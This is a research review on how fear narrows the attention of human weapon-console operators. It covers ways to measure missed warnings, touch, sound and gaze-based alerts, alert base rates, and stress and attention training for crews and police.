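In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks questions such as whether a particular track is climbing, then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. But a wrong answer may mean the operator saw the information and forgot it. Pausing a simulated attack also gives a frightened operator a rest, and repeated questions about altitude teach operators to watch altitude.

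Self-ratings avoid the interruption, but they measure how aware people think they are. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) used them with 18 participants in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. Participants monitored one simulated vehicle at a time, either a ground vehicle or a drone, while up to three others converged on it. They used camera feeds, a vibrating vest or both. With the cameras alone, they rated their awareness 5.3 points lower when monitoring the drone than when monitoring the ground vehicle.

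The rating adds scores for understanding and available attention, then subtracts a score for how demanding the situation feels. In the averages Wang and colleagues report, higher demand lowered the total by about 5.6 points and poorer understanding lowered it by 2.1, while a higher score for available attention raised it by 2.4. Most of the apparent loss of awareness therefore came from people finding the drone scenes more demanding, and they might have noticed just as many hazards.

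Participants also reported the number, positions and order of the hazards, which would have been a more direct test, but the paper analyses only their ratings of awareness and workload. An earlier comparison that it cites found that such ratings had more to do with people's confidence, whereas freeze questions measured what they knew. A tone announced each hazard and participants had unlimited time to respond, so the study provides little evidence about whether people notice an unexpected warning in time.

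A more realistic method is to plant an unexpected event, such as a civilian walking into the frame during a seemingly ordinary exercise. But an experimenter can surprise each person only about once, so the groups have to be large. An experiment would need about 163 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in misses from 30 to 45 percent. Few weapons programmes could spare that many trained operators.

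### Checking that the threat worked

If threatened and calm operators do equally well, the threat may have had no effect on attention or may not have frightened anyone. Experimenters should therefore measure state anxiety with a short questionnaire and record at least one bodily response. Skin conductance rises within seconds, but also rises with excitement. Pupils widen with arousal, but also when the screen gets darker. Cortisol in saliva peaks many minutes after the stressful event, so experimenters can use it to confirm that a session was stressful but not to identify the stressful moment. Heart rate can even fall if people freeze.

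It is better to analyse all participants and report how well the threat worked. Excluding people who did not seem frightened would spoil the comparison, since those who remain in the threatened group might be more anxious by nature than the calm group.

### An experiment for a weapon console

An adequate experiment would use qualified operators and the display they work with. Each operator would do eight ten-minute air-defence missions, four under threat and four in safety, in an order that varied between operators. In two of the four missions in each condition, the software would mark suspected targets with a box. Both conditions would have the same number of tracks and voice messages, so that overload could not explain a difference between them.

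In the threat missions, operators would receive a mild electric shock whenever a simulated missile hit the ship. They would know beforehand that some missiles would hit the ship whatever they did. The script would fix the number of hits, so that poor performers did not receive more shocks and become more anxious. Operators would lose the same small amount of pay for each hit in every mission, which would help to separate fear from the wish to do well.

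Each operator would face 48 warnings, half rated high priority by other crews and half rated low. Half of each kind would appear far from the hostile symbol, to separate narrowing by position from narrowing by importance. Every warning would require an action, such as querying a track or holding fire. Responses to harmless changes would provide the false-alarm rate. The main result would be the share of warnings missed, and eye tracking would help explain the misses. Operators would answer questions with the simulation frozen only at the end of the last mission.

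The sample size depends on the effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose threat raises misses of high-priority warnings from 10 to 15 percent and of low-priority ones from 20 to 35 percent. Threat then has an extra effect of 10 percentage points on low-priority warnings. Each operator would face 12 warnings in each of these four combinations. Chance alone would give the extra effect a variance of about 0.050 from one operator to another. If the true effect also has a standard deviation of 15 points between operators, that adds 0.0225. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, the number of operators needed is:

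(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.073 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 57

A sample of about 60 operators would allow for a few equipment failures and be large enough to detect an equally large combined effect of threat and target boxes. Identifying the operators most prone to narrowing would probably require more people, since Wyche and colleagues calculated that they needed 119 to relate three measures of attention to another test score.

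The last mission could include one unexpected event, with half the operators under threat. With 30 people in each group, this comparison could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in misses from 30 to 65 percent. Operators would also see 48 warnings in 80 minutes, far more than a real crew would, so they would be more prepared for them. The experiment would therefore probably underestimate how many warnings crews miss in service, even if it measured the effect of threat fairly well.

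The experimenters could not make operators believe they were about to die. Participants would have to give informed consent and be free to stop at any time, and each would choose a shock level that was unpleasant but tolerable. Their commanders should not know who refused or how anyone performed, because a soldier may find it hard to refuse a superior's request. The experimenters could use two shock levels to see whether a stronger threat causes more misses. Applying the result to a crew that expects a missile to hit would still be a guess, because the evidence on arousal does not establish that attention keeps changing in the same direction as fear increases.

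## Alerts by touch, sound and gaze tracking

If operators under threat miss warnings on a crowded screen, a designer could send the warnings through touch or sound. An air-defence supervisor staring at a hostile symbol can still feel a vibration on the wrist or hear a tone. The designer could also leave the warning on the screen and use an eye tracker to check whether the supervisor has looked at it.

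### One supply of attention or several

The case for using a second sense comes from Wickens's multiple resource theory. According to the theory, people have partly separate supplies of attention for different senses, so two visual tasks interfere with each other more than a visual task and an auditory one. A supervisor watching sixty tracks should therefore have some attention left for a sound or a vibration.

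Other researchers argue that all the senses depend on one central stage, which interprets signals and chooses responses, and that overload occurs at this stage. A busy supervisor's ears would then still pick up sounds, but the supervisor would have no capacity left to process them.

Both views could be partly right. Separate supplies might make a signal easier to detect, but interpreting it might still require the central stage. If so, a busy operator should understand a vibration with one fixed meaning more reliably than a sentence over the radio.

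### Vibration on the wrist

In a 1999 study, Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested 21 flight instructors in a cockpit simulator. The pilots had to notice when the automation changed its operating mode without a command. A third had only the usual visual indicator, a third wore a pager-like device that vibrated on the wrist, and a third had both. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), the pilots with only the visual indicator noticed 83 percent of the changes, and the others noticed nearly all of them. Pilots with the device responded to most events about a second sooner, and to one kind in about two seconds instead of five.

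Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* adds that vibration had the greatest advantage when the pilots were busiest, and did not make them worse at flying or at noticing other traffic. This is what multiple resource theory predicts. Vibrations on the inner and outer wrist signaled different kinds of change, and pilots misinterpreted only 7 of 168 vibrations. Touch can therefore convey a little information, although telling two signals apart is much easier than understanding which of forty tracks is friendly.

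Each group had only seven pilots, and the usual indicator was easy to improve on. In a companion study, Mark Nikolic and Sarter tried more conspicuous visual signals, including a strip across the bottom of both monitors. Pilots noticed more changes than with the usual indicator but still missed many. In a follow-up, such signals worked less well against a moving background of similar colours, much like that of a tactical map.

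In *A Meta-Analysis of Vibrotactile and Visual Information Displays for Improving Task Performance*, Prewett, Elliott and colleagues (2012) combined 45 studies and found that adding vibration to a task or to existing visual cues improved people's performance. That average covers many kinds of task, so it is weak evidence about rare warnings.

*Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi-sensory cues* (Hancock, Mercado and colleagues, 2013) is closer to military work. In the study, 60 people looked for targets on several screens, and they searched faster with a vibration, a sound or both than with no extra cue. But faster search does not mean that people notice more of what surrounds the target, as Yeh's experiment with cued tanks showed.

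Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, cite two studies from aviation and defence in which a vibrating vest or belt improved performance on complex tasks. They also warn that people can misjudge where on the body a vibration is or misunderstand what it means. In Sklar and Sarter's study, pilots sometimes missed a vibration on an arm they were using. A drone operator's hand is often on a joystick, and ships and armoured vehicles themselves vibrate, so the device's position would need testing in the real workplace.

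### Alarms that pilots do not hear

Inattentional deafness is the failure to notice a clearly audible sound because attention is elsewhere. In an experiment by Polly Dalton and Nick Fraenkel, 70 percent of people following one conversation failed to notice a man walking through the recorded scene for 19 seconds repeating "I'm a gorilla".

Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2014), in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, looked for the same effect in 28 pilots, who each made two simulated landings. An alarm sounded during both, and one also involved windshear, a sudden change in the wind. All the pilots noticed the alarm in the landing without windshear, so they could all hear it. In the landing with windshear, 11 of them (39 percent) did not report it or react properly. Only three of these 11 had made the landing without windshear first and so had already heard the alarm,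 which suggests that surprise contributed.

Brain recordings suggest that pilots fail to notice such alarms, rather than hearing them and choosing to disregard them, as investigators often assume. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, 13 pilots in a moving simulator missed 58 percent of alarms under a high workload. Their brains responded less strongly to the missed alarms than to those they noticed. The difference appeared in the N100, an electrical response about a tenth of a second after a sound, which is too early for a deliberate decision. It also appeared in the later P3a and P3b responses, which researchers associate with attention.

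The same study tested the pilots' working memory and their tendency to favour sight over hearing. Only the tendency to favour sight predicted how many alarms they missed, which suggests that vision competes directly with hearing. A brain-imaging study by Durantin, Dehais and colleagues (2017), *Neural signature of inattentional deafness*, points more towards a central limit. Two frontal regions were more active when people missed an alarm than when they heard it, and also when they flew badly. One of these regions was less strongly connected to the hearing areas during misses.

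Callan, Gateau and colleagues (2018), in *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, ran the experiment in a real light aircraft. Thirteen pilots listened for a particular chirp while an instructor gave them difficult tasks, such as a simulated engine failure. They detected 62 percent of the chirps on average, with individual pilots ranging from 35 to 84 percent, and missed more during harder manoeuvres. The average may be too low for pilots in general, because the researchers excluded five others for reasons that included missing too few chirps. The target chirps were also frequent and unrelated to the flight.

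Giving every fault on a console its own tone could make each alarm easier to miss. In *Busy and confused?*, 60 people missed only about 1 percent of target tones when they had no other task and heard one or two kinds of tone, but far more when they heard a greater variety during a demanding flying task. A harsher sound may help, according to *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026).

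### Spoken warnings at a ship's radar

*The Benefits and the Costs of Using Auditory Warning Messages* (Chamberland, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment that most closely resembles work at an air-defence console. Twenty-two students defended a simulated ship, classifying up to ten aircraft at a time as non-hostile, uncertain or hostile from figures such as altitude and IFF status. They also heard spoken messages about individual aircraft. A male voice giving threatening information always meant that an aircraft had just become hostile, and the students could ignore every other message.

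Although this warning was never wrong, the students failed to act on 22 percent of the changes within ten seconds. This rate was not significantly different from that in an earlier study, in which the only sign of a change was the aircraft's movement on the radar. The students' pupils widened at the male voice even when they did not act, so the voice seems to have caught their attention without their taking in the message. They were more likely to respond if they had looked at the aircraft in the previous five seconds (85 versus 71 percent).

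Chamberland and colleagues conclude that sight and hearing share one limited capacity. The comparison supports this only weakly, because it involved two separate groups of students, and finding no difference does not show that there was none. The students also had to combine the voice with the content of each message, which takes more thought than recognising a tone. The result fits the idea that a second sense helps people detect a signal but not understand it.

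The messages also seem to have made students more suspicious of the aircraft they mentioned. When students wrongly classified a non-hostile aircraft, they called it hostile in 10 percent of cases if they had just heard an irrelevant message about it, compared with 4 percent otherwise. For uncertain aircraft, the figures were 64 and 51 percent. A voice warning meant to protect a friendly jet should therefore begin with "friendly" or "hold fire" rather than a track number followed by a pause.

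### Systems that follow the eyes

A system with an eye tracker can limit alerts to things the operator has not looked at. Jei and colleagues tested this on 25 students, most of them in military training programmes, who commanded a simulated mission using three drones to protect a convoy. After an important event, such as the loss of a drone, the system showed a message, a colour change or a blinking box only if the student did not look at the relevant part of the main map within three seconds.

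Each student did one session with the system and one without. Scores, which depended mainly on the convoy's condition and the time taken, were higher on average with the system. But only the students who began without the system improved when they used it, while those who began with it scored about the same in both sessions.

Practice may not explain the whole benefit. If practice and the system each raised scores by a similar amount, the two gains would add up in the first group and cancel out in the second, which is the pattern the researchers found. The average over both groups therefore still favours the system, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had about a dozen students.

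It is less clear how the system helped. After an interruption, students did not make their first decision significantly faster with it. In interviews, 88 percent said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues see this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive and suggest that people may have used them unconsciously. The students may also have read the messages and taken them for an ordinary part of the display. The study does not report how many overlooked events the students went on to notice, which would be the most direct test.

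Such a system also wrongly treats looking at something as proof of noticing it. A visual cue on the main map cannot help someone who is looking at another screen, so the researchers are now testing added sound.

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system for managing pilots' attention during real combat manoeuvres. The pilots supervised what they were to treat as an autonomous autopilot while doing other combat tasks. With the system, they performed better, reported a lower workload and trusted the automation more, though more trust is an advantage only if the automation is reliable.

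### Taking away what holds attention

Tones, vibrations and messages all add information, which may not help someone who cannot stop attending to one thing. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) tested removing whatever held the person's attention. They asked 23 French defence staff to steer a ground robot by video and read the writing on a target. During the task, an experimenter triggered a low-battery warning, and the robot began driving back to base by itself. Three indicators on the screen changed to show why.

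Eight of the 12 people in the control group kept trying to inspect the target and said afterwards that they had noticed none of the changes. For the other 11 people, the video disappeared for one second, an explanation replaced it for three seconds, and the video then returned with the explanation over it for another three seconds. All 11 understood what had happened. Ten let the robot go home, and one chose to carry on, believing the battery would last.

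This is a large difference, but the text alone may have produced it, since it appeared where people were looking. A third group, shown the same text over uninterrupted video, would have separated the effect of the text from that of the removal. The experimenter also triggered the removal at the right moment, but a real console would have to detect the problem itself. The robot stood still while the video was gone, whereas a missile flying at 300 metres per second would cover 1.2 kilometres in those four seconds, which are a fifth of the time available in a 20-second engagement.

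In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) tested a milder version on 22 experienced air traffic controllers. The normal warning of a possible collision was a blinking red label beside the aircraft. The new version added a transparent orange-red flash that covered the whole screen for 0.3 seconds. Detection rose from 58 to 69 percent, and the average response time fell from 9.7 to 6.4 seconds. The controllers guided their other aircraft equally well with both warnings. By contrast, in an earlier test cited in the paper, removing information led controllers to detect more alarms but made them worse at their main task.

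Nobody had told the controllers what the flash meant. The half who worked it out detected 92 percent of warnings with the flash. The other half, some of whom thought it was a software fault or a deliberate distraction, detected 47 percent. Explaining the flash beforehand would probably help, but perhaps by less than these figures suggest, because the controllers who worked it out may also have been more alert.

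### How often an alert is true

All these methods depend on the alerts being worth attending to. Suppose a console warns the supervisor whenever the target of an engagement may be friendly. Let *p* be the share of targets that really are friendly, *h* the share of those that trigger the alert, and *f* the share of genuine enemies that trigger it by mistake. Then:

share of alerts that are true = *ph* ÷ (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

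The table uses invented figures and assumes that the alert catches 90 percent of friendly targets.

| Friendly targets | True alerts if 10% of enemies trigger it | True alerts if 1% of enemies trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% |

If ten of 1,000 engagements involved a friendly target, an alert with the higher false-alarm rate would sound correctly nine times and wrongly 99 times. The chance that a crew's first ten alerts would all be false is about 42 percent. Exercises could hide this problem if instructors planted a friendly aircraft in one engagement out of ten, because half of the alerts would then be correct.

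Zhu, in *The cognitive factors of auditory alarms deafness*, lists mistrust after false alarms, the "cry-wolf" effect, among the reasons why pilots fail to respond. If responding to such an alert means holding fire, the crew in this example lets 11 enemy missiles come closer for every friendly aircraft it spares. The crew may reasonably ignore the alert if it judges that the risk to the ship is too great.

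A louder alarm may help a crew that fails to hear it, but only further annoys a crew that has stopped believing it. Making the alert more sensitive would catch more friendly aircraft but add false alarms. It may be better to ask for a quicker response, such as a three-second check of altitude and IFF status instead of a halt. Sarter also describes likelihood alarms, which indicate whether a problem is possible, probable or certain. When workload is high, they are better than on-off alarms at helping operators decide when to interrupt their work.

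When an event is common, a smaller share of its detections are false positives. *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* reports 72 percent accuracy in detecting from a pilot's brain activity whether the pilot had missed an alarm. Massé, Bartheye and Fabre (2022), in *Classification of Electrophysiological Signatures With Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reached 76 percent. If an operator misses 40 of 100 alarms and the method is right 72 percent of the time for both missed and heard alarms, it would repeat 29 of the missed alarms and 17 of the heard ones, which is a reasonable trade. But asking the operator to press a button on hearing an alarm gives the same information without electrodes, and on average only 26 of the 64 electrodes gave usable signals in Callan's aircraft.

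### Fear, and contradictions the machine has not found

None of these experiments tested alerts on people who expected to be harmed. Callan's pilots came closest. They flew a real aircraft, sometimes low and with the engine idling, but an instructor sat beside them and the researchers measured workload, not fear. It is therefore unknown whether vibration keeps its advantage under threat. Police accounts are mixed. One officer felt the gun recoil but could not hear it, while another did not know he had fired.

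The accounts of narrowing also differ on how fear would affect attention to alerts. Under attentional control theory, frightened operators should easily notice a vibration or flash, but also every false alarm. Under Easterbrook's hypothesis, an alert that has usually been wrong may be among the first cues they stop noticing.

Better alerts also don't help when the system has not detected the contradiction. Some contradictions are easy to program for. On the Vincennes, a rule comparing the airliner's recorded climb with the expected path of an attack could have triggered a warning. Others depend on information outside the system, such as a voice report that two jets are on their way home, and the system cannot warn of those unless somebody enters the report.

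Gaze tracking can partly solve this problem. A console can detect that the supervisor has not looked at the altitude since the engagement began, even without a rule for what the altitude should be. It could then prompt the supervisor to check the altitude before launch and judge whether it is right. The system in *Eyes on the Mission* worked differently, giving cues only about events it had already detected. Gaze-based prompts would still require someone to decide in advance which figures need checking, and a prompt before every launch would soon become routine.

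## Training against attentional narrowing

Training could make people less afraid, so that their attention narrows less, or it could build habits, so that a supervisor checks the altitude without a prompt from the console. A course may do one without the other. Most trials have measured calm, marksmanship or reaction time, and few have counted the cues that trainees missed.

### Practice under graded stress

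In *Stress Exposure Training*, Driskell and Johnston divide the method into three phases. Trainees first learn how stress is likely to affect them and what they can do about it. An air-defence crew would learn that their hearts may pound, that several people will talk at once, and that they may stop checking the track table. They then practise skills in quiet conditions, such as doing two tasks at once or returning to a task after a distraction. Finally, they use these skills in exercises that gradually become more stressful, because intense stress at the start can interfere with learning and leave trainees feeling that they will fail.

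The method derives from stress inoculation training, which clinicians developed in the 1970s to treat phobias. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) combined 37 studies with 1,837 participants. The last column of the table expresses its correlations in standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size.

| Outcome | Comparisons | Correlation with training | Approximate advantage of trained people |
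|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about a particular task, such as giving a speech | 19 | 0.51 | 1.2 standard deviations |
| State anxiety | 40 | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| Performance | 11 | 0.30 | 0.6 |

The training calmed people more than it improved their performance. Longer courses reduced anxiety further but did not raise performance. Performance improved more when people acted out the stressful situation (0.48) than when they imagined it (0.16), which favours exercises over classroom work. Only one of the 11 performance comparisons came from outside a laboratory. Saunders and colleagues pooled all kinds of performance, so their average does not show whether trained people notice more.

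A crew cannot rehearse every kind of attack, so it matters whether the benefits of stress training carry over to new conditions. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, found that they did in the laboratory. According to Driskell and Johnston, people who had trained in noise later worked under time pressure, and vice versa. In a second experiment, people trained on one task and then did another. They kept the benefits in both experiments. This is encouraging, but noise and time pressure are much more similar to each other than either is to a missile attack.

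Stress training has some support from a test in a real aircraft. In *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight* (2011), McClernon, McCauley and colleagues taught 30 people with no flying experience in a simulator. Half also practised coping with stress while enduring painfully cold water. In a stressful real flight afterwards, this group flew more smoothly and instructors rated them higher. The experiment measured control of the aircraft, not whether the trainees spotted other traffic or a warning light.

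One skill from the second phase does concern attention. In a 1991 experiment by Robert Singer and colleagues, people learned when and why their attention was likely to wander, practised bringing it back, and then performed better in noise. This training should help operators if anxiety makes them distractible, as attentional control theory holds. But telling operators who are already staring at the hostile symbol to concentrate on the task could narrow their attention further, unless the task explicitly includes checking the altitude.

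### Shooting at someone who shoots back

Dutch researchers have tested practice under a more direct threat. *Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training for musicians, describes an early trial in which Raôul Oudejans divided 17 police officers into two groups. One group spent three one-hour sessions shooting at an opponent who fired back with cartridges of coloured soap, which hurt. The other shot at cardboard targets. Before the training, both groups were less accurate against the opponent than against cardboard. Afterwards, only the group that had practised on cardboard was still less accurate against the opponent.

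Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, obtained the same result with 27 officers, and the benefit was still there when they tested the officers again four months later. Few trials of this kind have such a long follow-up. The officers' eye movements suggested that they had become better at keeping their attention on relevant information, but the trial measured success by shot accuracy, which can improve when an officer looks harder at the target and less at everything else.

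Similar training has worked in sport and other fields. *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, a meta-analysis, found an average benefit of 0.67 standard deviations after excluding an outlier. However, the added pressure is not always responsible for the improvement. When 84 German police officers learned knife defence, those who practised with extra stressors improved no more than those who practised without them. The techniques were new to nearly all the officers, and basic practice may have mattered more at that stage.

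Deciding whether to shoot has proved harder to train than aiming. Li and Cui (2026), in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, describe a 2015 trial in which Nieuwenhuys and colleagues assigned 57 officers to a control group or to one of three kinds of practice lasting three weeks. Both before and after training, officers mistakenly shot about 10 percent of the time under low threat and 17 percent under high threat. None of the trained groups improved significantly more than the control group, but with only 10 to 18 officers per group, the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

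An earlier experiment by the same team suggests why. Officers fired their mistaken shots about 80 milliseconds sooner than their correct ones, and anxiety had no measurable effect on where they looked. They seem to have acted on their expectations before taking in what was there. A supervisor deciding whether to stop a launch faces a similar judgement. The trial therefore gives little reason to hope that a few weeks of training under realistic threat would prevent a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft.

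### Teaching people where to look

Athletes and marksmen can learn to control their gaze directly. The "quiet eye" is the last steady look at a target before a movement begins. Vine and colleagues cite experiments in which golfers who felt threatened before an important putt looked at the ball for less time and putted worse than golfers who felt able to cope. In an experiment that Li and Cui review, the quiet eye lasted 318 milliseconds in elite police officers and 265 milliseconds in rookies. When the suspect drew a phone instead of a gun, the rookies fired in 62 percent of trials and the elite officers in 18 percent. The two groups also differed in many ways besides gaze, which may help explain why the elite officers fired less often.

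In 2014, Lee Moore and colleagues trained 20 people on a simulated ship's gun, teaching them either quiet-eye technique or ordinary shooting technique. The quiet-eye group kept their eyes on the moving target more and hit closer to it. This skill suits a gunner, but a supervisor needs something closer to the opposite, because the system already does the aiming and the important information may be elsewhere.

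Police firearms courses have begun to teach officers where to look for a weapon. Martaindale (2021) gave one group 20 minutes of practice in telling guns from harmless objects, first in still pictures and then in video, while a control group practised identifying letters. The trained group later averaged 0.5 mistakes per person, compared with 1.3 in the control group. They had learned to look straight at the object, while the control group relied more on peripheral vision. The practice improved identification of one central cue, but Martaindale did not test whether people noticed anything else.

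Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024), in *When failure is not an option*, taught a broader method to 22 experienced German officers, while 23 others had conventional firearms training. The 22 officers learned to monitor their surroundings, watch a suspect's hands and hips, and keep the gun low so that it did not block their view. They became faster at shooting armed suspects. Both groups already made nearly all their decisions correctly, so the test could hardly detect any improvement in judgement. Olma and colleagues also describe an older trial in which police students answered questions about the scene during simulator practice. Observers later rated these students' awareness higher. Awareness is closer to what matters for console operators, but the ratings do not directly measure how many cues the students missed.

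Virtual reality could make such counts easier, because an instructor can put a bystander in a different place each time and record whether the trainee looks. The European Union's SHOTPROS project, which began in 2019, developed virtual exercises for police in which instructors can add stressors. Lisanne Kleygrewe and colleagues compared virtual and live police exercises in 2023. They measured heart rate, self-reported stress and mental effort, but not what officers noticed.

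Training in scanning is closer to a supervisor's job. Olivier Lefrançois and colleagues (2021) recorded 20 airline pilots landing in a simulator. About ten months later, seven of them studied their own eye movements alongside those of the most accurate pilots, and seven others received general advice on monitoring. The first group then flew better and scanned the instruments in a way more like that of the accurate pilots. In a 2009 road test by Anuj Pradhan and colleagues, young drivers who had learned to anticipate hidden hazards looked 64 percent of the time towards the places where one might appear, compared with 37 percent for untrained drivers.

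The driving result is especially relevant because the drivers learned to check places where nothing was visible yet. Supervisors could similarly learn to check for an IFF reply that has not come. Abernethy's participants became far better at seeing dim lights to the side after being told what they had missed, which is further evidence that practice can widen attention. None of these people was under serious threat, though, so a trained scan may still break down when the operator is afraid.

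### Attention training for soldiers

Attention bias modification is training meant to change how readily people attend to threatening things. In the usual exercise, two words appear on a screen, one threatening and one neutral. Both disappear, and the trainee responds to a small symbol that appears where one of them was. The trainee gradually learns to look towards threat if the symbol always replaces the threatening word, or away from threat if it always replaces the neutral one.

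In 2016, Ilan Wald and colleagues published the largest military trial, with 719 Israeli infantry soldiers. Some practised attending to threat before combat, on the theory that soldiers who avoid signs of danger are more likely to develop post-traumatic stress disorder. Four months after combat, 2.6 percent of those who had done four sessions had the disorder, compared with 7.8 percent of those with no training. At those rates, about 19 soldiers would need the training to prevent one case.

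The difference was only just statistically significant. Soldiers who did eight sessions also fared little better than untrained ones (6.7 percent), which is hard to explain if the training works. A larger problem in applying the result to weapon consoles is that the trial measured illness months later, not whether soldiers noticed more during the fighting. A supervisor trained to look towards threat might even find it harder to look away from the hostile symbol.

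### Drills that teach crews not to look

Armed forces have long relied on repetition to make skills survive stress. Driskell and Johnston cite an experiment in which soldiers kept practising the disassembly and assembly of a machine gun after they had mastered it. Eight weeks later, they made 65 percent fewer errors than a control group. Skills that need little attention should suffer less when attention is scarce. But people who have practised one response many times may persist with it when it is no longer correct. This matters more for engagement drills, which are correct only if the target is an enemy, than for disassembling a machine gun, which always follows the same order.

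Crews can also learn the wrong habit from the way an exercise is scored. Suppose a crew faces 20 simulated targets, one of them friendly, and instructors deduct one point for each second taken and 20 points for shooting the friendly aircraft. A crew that spends three seconds checking altitude and IFF status before each launch loses 60 points to avoid losing at most 20. It will score best by skipping the check, and will practise doing so 19 times without a bad result for each time it shoots the friendly aircraft.

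Instructors could fix this by deducting more than 60 points for shooting the friendly aircraft. They could instead make five of the 20 targets friendly, but crews would then expect friendly aircraft far more often than they would meet them, and might hesitate in a real attack. Giving points for the check, whatever the target turns out to be, would also help.

Crews may also need to see the automation fail during training. Jennifer Bahner and colleagues (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with the help of software that diagnosed faults. During training, some students had seen the software make wrong diagnoses, while others had only been told that it could. The first group later checked the diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. This fits the simulator studies in which pilots missed fewer surprising events if something had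 already gone wrong. Bahner's study is one of the few on training that concern the use of contradictory information, but the students had no reason to be afraid.

### Navy teams at simulated consoles

The US Navy has done the most relevant work with weapon crews. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris write in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* that the attacks involving the Vincennes and the Stark led to the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. Its researchers used a laboratory with six workstations that imitated those in an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre. They studied how to improve both displays and training, and Driskell and Johnston's three phases were part of this work.

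Some of the training tried to broaden the attention of the team rather than of each person. In an experiment that Driskell and Johnston describe, three-person teams under stress became less likely to see the task as shared. The researchers then taught other teams how stress affects teamwork, had them practise giving each other feedback, and put them through a realistic simulation. These teams kept a broader view of the group's task and performed better under stress than untrained teams.

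Speaking up seems to require its own practice. Kimberly Smith-Jentsch and colleagues (1996) compared ways of teaching people to be assertive with teammates. Several methods made people view assertiveness more favourably, but only those who had practised and received feedback behaved more assertively in a later exercise. A lecture on "forceful backup" may therefore do little to help a junior sailor who sees that the captain has missed something.

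Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty (1999) trained naval teams to change how they communicated as pressure rose. Members learned to pass on information before anyone asked for it, so that a busy commander would not have to remember to ask. The trained teams did better than a control group in simulated air defence. If somebody routinely announces that a track is climbing, a commander who hears and takes in the message can learn of it without looking at the altitude.

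Marvin Cohen and colleagues (1998) taught naval officers to look for evidence against their assessment of a track, explain it, and ask whether the explanation had become too strained. If time was short, officers could stop and act at once. After the training, they identified more conflicting evidence in air-defence scenarios. Of the outcomes measured in the programme, this is the closest to noticing an altitude that contradicts a hostile label. However, the officers had been asked to assess a track, so the result does not show what they would overlook with a missile seconds away.

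In other work from the programme, however, Driskell and Johnston report that people who learned to consider few alternatives, search quickly and decide without a long review did better on a realistic task under time pressure than people who learned to analyse every option. This may well be the best approach to most engagements, but it could fail in the rare one where the first interpretation is wrong, and such failures would barely change an average score. Crews could decide quickly but always make the same one or two checks for a friendly aircraft first.

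These experiments are good evidence that training can improve teamwork and judgement at a weapon console. The stress came mainly from workload, time pressure and ambiguous information, so the experiments do not show that training keeps frightened crews from missing cues. Later military research has not shown this either. *Toward Understanding Development of Team Resilience during Stress Exposure Training* (Johnston and Patton, 2022) studied US Army squads on a three-day course, but looked at their stress reactions, attitudes and learning.

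Team training also works only if someone else has noticed the warning and can reach the person who needs it. Other people had recognised the mistake before the Gettysburg fired its second missile, which suggests that practice in speaking up could have helped. But they were spread across several ships that had seldom worked with the cruiser, so a course for one ship's crew would not have let them practise together.
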